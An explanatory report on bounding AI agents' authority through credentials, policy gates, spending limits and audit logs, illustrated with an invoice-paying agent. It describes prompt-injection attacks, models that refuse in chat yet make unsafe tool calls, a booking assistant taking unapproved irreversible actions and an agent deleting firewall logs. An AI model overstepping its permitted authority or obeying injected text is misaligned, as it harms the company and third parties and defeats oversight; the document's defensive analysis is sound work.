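# Bounding an AI agent's authority and proving the bounds hold: credentials, policies, limits, refusals and logs

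## What it means to bound an AI agent's authority

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a request to a bank. Bounding the agent's authority means fixing in advance what it can do with those tools, on which resources and at what cost, so that the limits hold even when the model makes a mistake or somebody tricks it. A company that lets an agent spend money needs such limits, and its auditors, suppliers and finance staff need evidence that the limits hold.

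### How an agent acts

The model produces only text, and the harness does the rest. The harness is the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its log. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft circulating at the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a cycle that starts when a user or another system supplies a task. The harness sends the model its context, which consists of the instructions, tool descriptions and results of earlier calls. The model's output selects a tool, and the harness makes the call and adds the result to the context for the next round. This repeats until the model or the surrounding program reaches a stopping condition.

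A tool call has no effect until some service accepts it, and the service has no access to the agent's instructions. It checks a credential, a secret or signed token that it accepts as proof of identity or permission. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose job is to summarize issues from one engineering project, but whose credential can read many projects. The issue tracker would accept a read of any of them, because the instruction to stay within one project exists only in the prompt.

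According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), either a user delegates authority to an agent or an administrator issues it to the agent's own identity. In either case, the credentials and permissions the agent can use determine what it can do.

### The invoice agent

A constructed example will serve throughout. A company runs an agent that handles supplier invoices, and gives it four permissions:

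- read the supplier mailbox
- look up purchase orders
- pay invoices
- post to one chat channel

The agent may pay invoices of up to €500 each, up to a total of €5,000 a day. Everything else is outside its authority, including changing a purchase order or a supplier's bank details.

### Principles from older systems

Computer security had rules for limiting authority by the mid-1970s. One of them is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. For example, an invoice agent that only needs to read purchase orders gets no permission to edit them.

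Bounding an agent's authority takes more than a list of permitted tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back, and the authority that passes to any sub-agent. The €500 limit restricts an argument, while stripping bank details out of a purchase-order lookup would restrict the data that comes back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and ties permissions to the current task, with explicit authorization for anything wider. However, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes fine-grained permission control as uncommon in practice, and cites one agent system, IronClaw, that has four coarse permissions for its sandboxed tools.

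Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, without relying on an earlier answer that may be outdated. The invoice agent's eleventh payment of the day needs its own check because the first ten have changed the running total. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from four other countries, warns about systems that check permissions only once, at startup. An attacker who gets in later can exploit the outdated "allow".

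Under fail-safe defaults, an agent has no access unless a written rule permits it. If the company adds a refund tool and nobody writes a rule for it, the invoice agent cannot issue refunds. The choice of default also affects how soon mistakes are noticed, because someone will complain within the day about a wrongly blocked payment, while a wrongly permitted one may go unnoticed for months.

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on a user's behalf even though every permission check works as designed. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user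 named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there. The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and authorizes the holder to write to it. The user would then have had to supply authority over the billing file along with its name.

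The invoice agent is a deputy of this kind because it has the power to move the company's money, and suppliers who lack that power can email it.

### What differs from ordinary software

The programmer of a conventional payment script fixes the sequence of calls, so a reviewer can read the code and work out which requests it can send. An agent's model, however, chooses each call at run time based on whatever its context contains. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that even identical prompts may lead to different actions.

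This can cause trouble even without an attacker. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a case, reported by ABC News on August 10, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes made unapproved changes in the booking system, reserved classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that even a tightly authorized agent may exploit a vulnerability or pick up an orphaned credential while pursuing its goal.

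An attacker can steer an agent through the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. A line in a supplier's PDF such as "our account has changed, pay the new one today" enters the same stream as the company's instructions. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable" deputy, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw, and recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model.

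He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Strictly applied, the rule would take the payment tool away from the invoice agent, since any stranger can write to the mailbox. A company that keeps the tool anyway is accepting a risk. With both limits in force, bad payments can cost at most €5,000 a day, or €150,000 over thirty days if nobody notices.

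### Model refusal and gate refusal

"Refusal" can mean two different things. In a model refusal, the model declines to do what someone has asked. In a gate refusal, a component outside the model denies a request, whatever the model was trying to do. That component can be the policy engine, which applies written rules to allow or deny each request, or the enforcement point, which every request must pass through and which carries out the policy engine's decision.

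Experiments suggest that models' refusals in chat do not reliably carry over to their use of tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three matched versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as one with an approval field that read "skip_approval". The main measure is the share of harmful requests refused by a model in plain chat that led to an unsafe call once it had tools. Without the added pressure, this share ranged from 10% to 52% across five open-weight models. Safety reminders in the system prompt cut it from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral 7B.

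Some of the gap may come from wording, because the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools. The models are also fairly small. Still, Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026) had already found a similar gap in every frontier model it tested. In the *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests, models even declined a request in words after they had issued the tool call.

Better training may lower these rates, but a rate measured on past prompts does not limit what the agent can do on the next one. Only a gate refusal therefore counts as a bound. A model that usually declines suspicious invoices could still pay one of any size, whereas an enforcement point that denies any payment above €500 caps the loss on each payment, provided that the agent has no other route to the payment service and cannot change the rule or impersonate another agent.

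Millstone and colleagues, who work at a company with a production system of this type, measured the difference in 3,621 trials against mock versions of two business services. An agent failed if protected data reached it or its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, agents restrained only by a prompt failed in 57.6% of trials, and agents behind an outside gate failed in 0.2%. With the gate, the share of tasks that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but more tasks ended both safely and usefully. The trials did not cover cumulative limits, so they don't provide direct evidence about a rule like the €5,000 daily cap.

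A gate also does not judge whether a request inside the limits is legitimate. If a forged invoice for €480 matches a real purchase order, a gate that checks only amounts will let it through.

### Configured, enforced, logged, checked

"The agent has a €500 limit" can mean four things, and people often confuse them. A configured limit is a number in a settings file or a prompt. It records what somebody intended, but it can have no effect if a field name is misspelled. With an enforced limit, the enforcement point rejects a request to pay €740.

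A limit is logged when somebody keeps records of the payments and the decisions. Logging is separate from enforcement, since a system can record "limit exceeded" and send the money anyway, or block the payment and record nothing. The log's value also depends on who can alter it. In one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a software-update agent deletes firewall logs because a user slipped that request into an ordinary task and the agent's permissions allowed it.

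A limit is independently checked when someone outside the company's agent operation compares the log with a record that neither the agent nor its harness controls, such as the bank's statement. An auditor can use that comparison to determine whether a payment above €500 left the account in March, but not whether the gate was working. If every invoice in March was below €500, the statement would look the same with the gate switched off. Testing the gate requires sending a request above €500 and seeing whether it fails.

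### One payment, from request to log

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for €430. The agent reads it and finds the matching purchase order, and the model outputs a call to the payment tool with the supplier's number and the amount. The harness sends the call to the enforcement point, along with the agent's identity. The platform, not the model, supplies that identity. If the model could write it, an agent could escape its own narrow policy, as Millstone and colleagues note.

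The enforcement point sends the request to the policy engine. The rules permit this agent to pay invoices, and €430 is under the limit for one invoice. The day's payments total €3,900, so this one would bring them to €4,330, which is under the daily limit of €5,000. The policy engine therefore returns "allow".

The credential broker, a service that holds the real credentials, only now supplies narrow, short-lived access for this payment. The model never receives the secret, and Kasselman and colleagues require this separation in their draft. The payment service checks the access, moves the money and records the payment in its own books. The enforcement point logs the agent's identity, the action, the decision and the time. The result goes back to the model, which posts a note in the chat channel.

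These parts need not be separate programs. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a single gateway on a different machine from the agent holds the policies, keys and brokered secrets and keeps the audit record.

The policy engine would refuse an invoice for €740, so the broker would release nothing and no money would move. The refused amount should not count toward the daily total. The *aiAuthZ* gateway similarly leaves denied calls out of its call counters so that an attacker cannot use up the limit with rejected requests. If the policy engine were down, the enforcement point would have to refuse the €430 invoice too. In both cases the payment service would have no entry, and only the gate's own log would record the refusal.

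## Writing limits as claims that records can settle

The enforcement point applies each limit on the invoice agent as a rule to every request, and an auditor later checks it as a claim about what happened. A company should write the claim before it builds the system, because the claim determines which records the system must keep. If the payment log doesn't record amounts, for example, an auditor can't use it later to check a limit on payment size.

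### From a task to a list

The instruction "Handle supplier invoices" contains nothing a policy engine can check. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate an agent's task into access requirements before the agent asks for authorization, but they leave the method outside the scope of their draft. For a fixed job like this one, a person can do the translation verb by verb. Each verb needs an action, a resource, limits on the arguments that determine its effect, and any approval that must already exist.

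| Action | Resource | Limits on the arguments | Approval needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | Supplier mailbox | No other mailbox | None |
| Look up a purchase order | Purchase-order records | Lookup only | None |
| Pay an invoice | Supplier-payments account | At most €500 each and €5,000 a day, and only to the supplier's bank account on file | A purchase order that an employee has approved |
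| Post a message | One chat channel | No other channel | None |

Whoever writes the list has to make decisions that the task description left open. For example, "Pay invoices" does not specify who may receive the money. The payee limit in the table blocks a payment to a new account number that arrived by email. Nothing in the list covers a €740 invoice, so it goes to the finance staff.

### Four elements and three verdicts

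Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict

All four must be in place before anyone reaches a verdict. The idea comes from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard under which practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this check because it doesn't include a policy, period or record.

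An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one authentic action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

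Records can't settle some rules. No record can have a reliable field for "legitimate invoice", and according to Zhao, records also can't settle a rule such as "discloses no identifying information". The company can instead require a matching purchase order and payment to the bank account on file, both of which it can check. The forged €480 invoice from the earlier example would still pass, but the money would go to the genuine supplier.

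Zhao illustrates the method with constructed records from an agent that emails documents, but has not tested it on deliberately planted violations. The definition is therefore a reasoned proposal with no measured error rate.

### Rewriting the daily limit

"The agent cannot spend more than €5,000 a day" is really two claims. "Cannot" is a claim about the gate, which needs a test. Payment records can settle the other claim, about what the agent did:

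*On each day from 1 to 31 March 2026, the invoice agent's payments from the supplier-payments account totaled at most €5,000, as version 3 of the payment policy requires.*

Its four elements are as follows:

- **Policy:** version 3, in force all month. A day runs from midnight to midnight in Brussels. A payment counts when the bank accepts the instruction, and refunds do not reduce the total.
- **Actions and period:** every payment that the agent made from this account in March.
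- **Records and writers:** the bank's payment record, which the bank writes and the finance staff export, including the identifier of the client that sent each payment; and the policy's change history, which the finance system writes.
- **Decision rule:** contradicted if the agent's payments on any day exceed €5,000; supported if the bank's record is complete and shows that no day exceeded it; otherwise undecidable.

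A daily limit depends on how the day is defined. In winter, midnight UTC is 1 a.m. in Brussels, so a gate that reset its counter at midnight UTC could allow €5,000 between midnight and 1 a.m. in Brussels, then another €5,000 later the same day. Using the bank's booking date could make permitted spending look like a breach. If the bank books weekend payments on Monday, three days of permitted spending could appear as €15,000 under one date.

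Suppose the record for March 12 shows €4,700 in payments with the agent's identifier and €1,400 with no identifier. That day is undecidable because the agent's total could be anywhere from €4,700 to €6,100. On March 13 every identifier is missing, but the whole account paid out only €4,800, so the agent stayed within its limit no matter who sent the payments. On March 19 the agent's identified payments come to €5,210, which contradicts the claim for the month regardless of who sent the unidentified payments on March 12.

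The claim is also narrower than the original sentence. It does not cover other company accounts, so the company needs a separate claim that the agent has no access to them.

### The fields a record needs

The company can use its claims to decide which fields its records need. A field is necessary if, without it, an auditor might be unable to tell whether a claim is true. Checking the daily total requires the agent's identity, the paying account, the amount, the currency and the time. Checking the payee requires the supplier number and the receiving account. Checking the approval requires the purchase-order number, which the auditor can use to look up who approved the order and when. The auditor also needs the policy version behind each decision, and an identifier shared by the gate's log and the bank's record to match their entries.

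The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes a set of functions called an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, and requires at least seven kinds of information in its audit events:

- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system that delegated authority, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier for matching related events
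- any security assessment or risk state that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or other remedial event, and its cause

The list leaves out the arguments of the action, as Zhao points out. A minimal entry for the €430 payment would give the agent, the payment tool, "pay invoice", "allow", the time and an identifier. An entry for a €4,300 payment to a stranger's account would look the same. Twelve such entries in one day would not show whether the agent had kept to the daily limit, because twelve payments within the €500 cap could total €600 or €6,000. They would not settle claims about the payee or a matching purchase order either. The draft calls for a versioned policy, but the seven items do not include the version.

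A second draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) proposes a signed record that commits cryptographically to the exact request that was authorized. An auditor can use this commitment to check a copy of the request, but somebody still has to keep the copy to show the amount. Keeping the request's arguments also means storing personal and commercial data, so Zhao recommends that the second, independently written record hold only the fields the decision rule needs.

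Requiring a field does not ensure that it contains anything useful. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, made 164 copies of three constructed decision records and put one defect in each copy. Schema validation, an automatic check of a record's structure, rejected every copy with a deleted required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were empty. A payment log therefore needs stricter checks, such as whether the amount is a positive number and whether the purchase order exists, though a false entry could pass those too.

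### What a bare action log leaves open

Adding the arguments still does not settle how events relate to one another. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives four yes-or-no questions that nobody can answer from a log that records only that an action occurred, when, and whether it was permitted. For each question, it also gives the smallest addition to the log that would make it answerable.

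| Question | Smallest addition |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The category of the data, and the type of channel or boundary it crossed |
| Was a human able to intervene? | Who had the authority to intervene, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | A link from the source that was read to the message that was sent, and the side of the barrier each was on |
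| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The grant, its scope and any revocation, tied to the moment of use |

Janssen's general criterion is that the record needs both a type, which assigns an event to the relevant category, and a relation, which connects it to other events or to an authority. Suppose the invoice agent looks up a purchase order that contains a supplier's bank details, then posts to the chat channel. Its permissions allow both actions. An auditor needs a recorded link between the two events to tell that something from the order reached the channel, and data categories to tell whether it was the bank details or only the order number.

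That link is hard to record for an agent because the information passes through a language model between the lookup and the post. Janssen excludes information flows through a model's internal state unless somebody instruments them. He presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a well-structured record can be incomplete or false. He has planned an experiment in which three expert panels would answer the same questions using different kinds of record, but he has not reported results.

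### Finding excess privilege in a configuration

A reviewer can check some limits before the agent runs by comparing its declared configuration, which lists its tools and permissions, with the table of permitted actions. Any tool or permission the task does not need is excess privilege. For example, a reviewer can find a mailbox credential that opens every mailbox in the company, or a purchase-order tool that can also edit orders.

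The difficult part is deciding what the task needs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, collected 1,187 configurations from six sources and tested methods for flagging excess capabilities. The sources range from public workflow templates to synthetic examples, and the "correct" answers came from four different processes:

- For CrewAI, n8n and MCP configurations, two language models judged which capabilities the task did not need.
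- For InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark, the team labeled the attacker's tools as excess.
- For SWE-agent, a coding agent, capabilities that it declared but did not use in a recorded run counted as excess.
- For the synthetic configurations, the team added the excess permissions itself.

The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of excess capabilities that the method finds:

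F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rule that flags every capability has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of capabilities that are excess. That share is 43% across the whole collection, so this useless rule has an F1 of 0.601. The table compares it with a scanner that combines five rules and with a language model that was not used in the labeling.

| Source | Flag everything | Combined scanner | Language-model judge |
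|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| InjecAgent | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| Synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |
| All sources | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

The scanner does slightly worse than flagging everything on MCP and SWE-agent, and the judge does much worse on SWE-agent, even though both methods do modestly better in the pooled scores in the last row. The near-perfect results on InjecAgent reflect how the team assembled the data. The user's tool always comes first in those configurations, followed by the attacker's tools, so a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any tool names, finds all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms.

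Large MCP servers also dominate the pooled score, and one of them largely determines the margin on that source. That leaves CrewAI and n8n, where the gains held up in the checks that Zhao and colleagues report, but the labeling models agreed least on these two sources. The scanner's pooled precision is 0.511, so about half of its flags are wrong. A company could use such a scanner to list permissions for someone to review, but the scores do not justify claiming that a configuration grants no excess permissions.

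More specialized tools compare permissions with specific tasks. *Aletheia* (2026) tests whether the permissions a coding agent's rules request are necessary for a given task. *SkillScope* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and resources for agents. It picks out a small set of suspicious actions from those a skill could take, then checks them against generated user tasks.

### Deriving permissions from the task

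A person can write the invoice agent's list once, but an agent that gets a different task every hour would need a new list each time. Researchers have therefore tried to derive permissions automatically. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports that an early design, Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), generates a policy each time the agent attempts an action.

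The most direct method is to ask a model which permissions an agent needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, by Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), gave models 120 terminal tasks and had them decide which files an agent could read, write or execute. People reviewed the reference answers. According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), frontier models left out permissions the work needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making a model stricter or more lenient overall would therefore not solve the problem.

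Noyan instead trained a small classifier to predict the permissions before the agent starts. He trained it on 500 task descriptions from six departments of an invented company and tested it on another 100. The 15 possible permissions were weighted by risk. A permission was granted only if it was allowed for the department, predicted by the classifier and not part of a prohibited combination. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

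That figure also counts permissions removed by mistake. At the setting used for the main comparison, 21% of test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, and 23% had at least one they didn't need. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, the figures were 11% and 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and have a precision of at least 0.90. No tested setting of either model met both conditions. An attacker might also poison the task description that the classifier reads, which would make it grant too much, so the invoice agent's task description should come from the company, never from a supplier's email.

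Permissions learned from an agent's successful runs may be too broad, because the agent may have accessed more than it needed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from the written procedures in agent skills, which describe the tools and files for each step. A model turned the procedures into tasks, carried them out by delegating steps to subagents, and assigned permissions for each step. Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed an independent model's checks and became training data.

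The training raised the precision of tool permissions from 59.9% to 73.3% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. For files and other workspace resources, precision rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, so about two in five of these permissions were still unnecessary by this measure. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%, even with tighter permissions.

Training can also discourage an agent from using authority it does not need. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defined sufficient authority for each task and penalized a small model for exceeding it. In a selected training run, uses of excess authority on 500 held-out tasks fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and safe completion rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The paper recommends using this training in addition to permission gates.

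There may not be one correct answer for these systems to find. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where a task has several minimal permission sets. For example, an agent looking up a supplier's name might need access to either the purchase orders or the supplier directory. Either is enough, and neither includes the other. MiniScope, a system that derives permissions from how a service's access scopes contain one another, chooses between such options using assigned costs. Somebody has to set those costs, and different costs could lead it to choose a different permission set.

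*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these methods, and recommends measuring wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The systems measured here choose tools, files and departmental permissions, but not spending limits. A task description does not show how much the company is prepared to lose in a day, so a person still has to set the €500 and €5,000 limits.

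## Keeping credentials in a store the agent cannot read

An agent can bypass its table of permitted actions if it holds a key that allows more than the table does. Suppose the invoice agent's harness stores a bank key that authorizes payments of any amount to anyone. An attacker who copies the key can call the bank directly and bypass the policy engine. The company needs to keep the key where neither the model nor the harness can read it, and have a credential broker use it on the agent's behalf.

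### Where agents' keys are now

Many agents reach outside services through tool servers, programs that offer tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. A tool server needs its own credential for the service behind it, often a static key, which is a fixed string that works until somebody cancels it. As Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes, the key usually sits in a configuration file, and the host application passes it to the server as a command-line argument or as an environment variable, a named setting that any code in the same process can read.

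*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) estimated how common this is by having a language model classify the README files of 5,205 code repositories. About 53% of the servers relied on static API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access through a token. Of the API keys, 79% came from environment variables. These figures are rough, because the model could not identify the type of credential for 26.4% of the servers. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells credential-management products.

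In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a different connection, between the agent's software and the tool server. Of the 7,973 live remote servers they probed, 29% required static tokens or keys, 30.45% required OAuth, and 40.55% offered their tools to anyone. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. An outside probe cannot detect which key a server uses for the service behind it, so the 29% does not show that static keys have become rarer since Skverer's survey. Some static tokens also give little protection. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of 414 internet-facing servers, found tokens that were predictable or empty.

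### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is open-source software that routes requests to many model providers and holds the keys for them. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's understanding of the cause. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner, Trivy, without fixing its version, and so picked up a compromised copy. The scanner ran in the same environment as the release steps, where the credentials for publishing new versions were stored as static secrets. The attackers took those credentials and used them to publish the poisoned versions.

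FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, describes it in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A tool-server plugin in a code editor had installed litellm 1.82.8 as a dependency. The malware ran whenever Python started and, because of a bug, kept launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, then sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM told everyone who had installed either compromised version to replace every secret on the machine. Users of the official Docker image were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to fixed versions.

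LiteLLM reported that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads, though this is not a count of affected machines, since automated builds may download the same package many times.

Static keys made both stages of the attack worse. The scanner could read publishing credentials it didn't need, and those credentials still worked after the attackers copied them elsewhere. The keys that the malware then found on users' machines also still worked after being copied.

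### One request through a broker

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, by Hartman (2026), sets out a full design for avoiding this. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. It has no IETF working group behind it, and it expired on September 30, 2026. Hartman cites the LiteLLM attack as motivation and says it affected about 500,000 corporate identities, a figure that does not appear in the accounts from LiteLLM, PyPI or FutureSearch.

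When the invoice agent needs to look up a purchase order, the broker first has to know which program is asking. A password for the broker would be another secret to steal, so Hartman builds on SPIFFE, a specification for identifying running programs, or workloads. Each workload gets a name and a short-lived signed document that proves the name belongs to it. The workload needs no secret to request this document.

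SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how this works in SPIRE, a program that implements the specification:

1. A SPIRE process on the agent's machine proves the machine's identity to a central server, for example with a document that the cloud provider issued and can confirm.
2. The agent's program asks the local SPIRE process for an identity.
3. The SPIRE process asks the operating system about the program, such as which user account runs it and where its file is.
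4. It compares the answers with the properties that an administrator registered, and hands over the identity document if they match.

In CB4A this identity covers one session and lasts an hour by default. It shows which program sent a request, but a poisoned library inside that program would have the same identity. SPIFFE also relies on whoever runs the machines to isolate workloads well enough that one cannot steal another's credentials.

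Workload identity alone does not keep a key away from the agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), version 1.21 of HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, lets an agent retrieve secrets directly by presenting its SPIFFE identity. The agent no longer needs an initial password, but it still receives the key. Hartman instead gives only the broker access to the vault.

#### The signed request

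The harness next sends the broker a *task request envelope*, a structured message signed with the agent's identity. It contains that identity and the service, action, resource, scope and requested lifetime. For this lookup, the harness would request read access to one purchase order for 60 seconds.

The envelope can also include a justification, such as "matching an invoice to its order". Hartman forbids the policy engine to use this text in its decision and keeps it only for investigating incidents. The model writes the justification after reading suppliers' emails, so an attacker who can influence the model can influence the justification. For example, a forged email might lead the agent to request permission to edit the order, with the justification "finance has approved this correction". An engine that ignores the justification refuses the request because no rule lets this agent edit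 orders. If the engine considered the justification, the attacker could keep trying new wordings until one worked.

The decision depends instead on the agent's identity, the access requested, the policy and the agent's past pattern of requests. Hartman concludes that following the draft eliminates the risk from manipulated justifications. However, the draft sends some riskier requests for approval to a person who sees the justification and could still be persuaded by a false one.

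#### Deciding and dispensing

CB4A divides the broker into two parts. The policy engine decides whether to approve a request and has no access to credentials. The second part, the *credential delivery point*, provides access only when the policy engine has signed an approval, and makes no policy decisions itself. It takes the long-lived key from the vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token with the approved scope, and erases the key from its memory.

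This division protects the keys from an attacker who takes over the policy engine, but not from one who takes over the delivery point. The first attacker can still approve requests, and could get tokens by sending those requests from a compromised agent. The second can copy keys as the delivery point uses them, and then needs nobody's approval to use them.

#### The lease

The delivery point keeps a lease for each token, recording that the token is outstanding and when it expires. Nobody can renew a lease. The agent uses the token to fetch the purchase order, and when the 60 seconds are over it has to make a new request, which requires a new decision. The delivery point can also cancel a lease early if something looks wrong.

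All of this fails if the agent can find a key somewhere else, such as in an old configuration file. The draft therefore blocks the agent's access to the vault through the network, the vault's permissions and the file system. It also recommends network rules that stop agents from bypassing the broker, because a compromised agent will not choose to use it.

### Three ways to supply access

The purchase-order lookup used a short-lived token, the method Hartman prefers. He describes two others, and they differ mainly in what an attacker would find on the agent's machine.

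| Method | What the agent holds | Cost | Main failure | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy that adds the credential | A session token for the proxy, but no key to the service | An extra network hop on every call, and a proxy that understands each service's format | Every call stops if the proxy goes down | Sensitive actions, or services that cannot issue short-lived tokens |
| Short-lived derived token | A token that works for seconds or minutes | One request to the broker for each token | A thief can use the token until it expires, and its scope may be wider than the task | Services that can issue narrow tokens |
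| Long-lived key, revoked afterwards | The real key | Issuing and revoking keys on the service | The key keeps working if revocation fails | Older services that support nothing else |

#### The proxy

With a proxy, the agent sends its request without a credential. The proxy checks the request, adds the credential, forwards the request to the service and returns the response. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a group of healthcare agents that work this way. An audit had found their credentials in shell settings, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The new design puts a small proxy next to each agent to hold all its credentials and to limit the rate, size and destinations of its requests. An attacker who takes over an agent can still send requests through the proxy, but can't steal the credentials.

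#### The derived token

Large cloud providers and GitHub already issue short-lived tokens, so a broker for their services needs no proxy. The agent calls the service directly, which avoids an extra network hop. However, the broker can limit a token's scope only in ways the service can enforce.

If the bank offers the invoice agent a token for "make payments" with no maximum amount, 60 seconds is long enough to send €50,000. Hartman's sample envelope has no field for an amount either. The company should therefore send payments through a proxy, which receives the amount and the receiving account with every request and can have the policy engine check both. Derived tokens are enough for reading the mailbox and looking up orders if those services can issue read-only ones.

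The choice also determines what the broker can log. A proxy can log every request it forwards, while a broker that issues tokens can log only that it issued one, to which agent and with what scope. To learn what the agent did with the token, an auditor needs the service's own log.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) measures how far narrow tokens reduce an attacker's reach. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a security vendor, built a small broker that issues a token for each delegated task. In 2,000 randomized scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with a shared, broad credential could perform all 8,100 actions in a synthetic environment. With the broker's tokens, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, 1.5 on average. The gap is this large partly because the shared credential covered everything by design. The attacker's reach also stayed the size of the task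 however large the environment was, which is the more useful result. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, so checking every call added almost no time compared with running the model.

#### The revoked key

Giving the agent the real key is the weakest method, and Hartman recommends against it for new systems. During the task, the agent's machine holds the kind of credential the LiteLLM malware was looking for. The key must then be revoked afterward. If the revocation request fails and nobody notices, the company has a static key that still works, while its records may list the key as revoked.

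### What a 60-second life changes

A key that is valid for 90 days lasts 129,600 times as long as a token that is valid for 60 seconds. If a thief copies each at a random moment in its life, the key has 45 days left on average and the token has 30 seconds.

That ratio compares one key with one token, but an agent uses many tokens. If the invoice agent needs 12 a day, and their lifetimes don't overlap, it holds a live token for 720 seconds a day, or 64,800 seconds over 90 days. A thief who looks at the machine at a random moment would therefore find a live token 1/120 of the time, whereas a static key would always be there. The earlier ratio is still correct as a comparison of how long each credential stays useful once stolen.

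The LiteLLM malware sent the credentials it found to a server for the attackers to collect and use later. Any 60-second tokens among them would probably have expired by then. PyPI makes a similar argument for its Trusted Publishers system, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. Dholakia and Jaff planned to adopt that system.

However, a short life does little against an attacker who is already in place:

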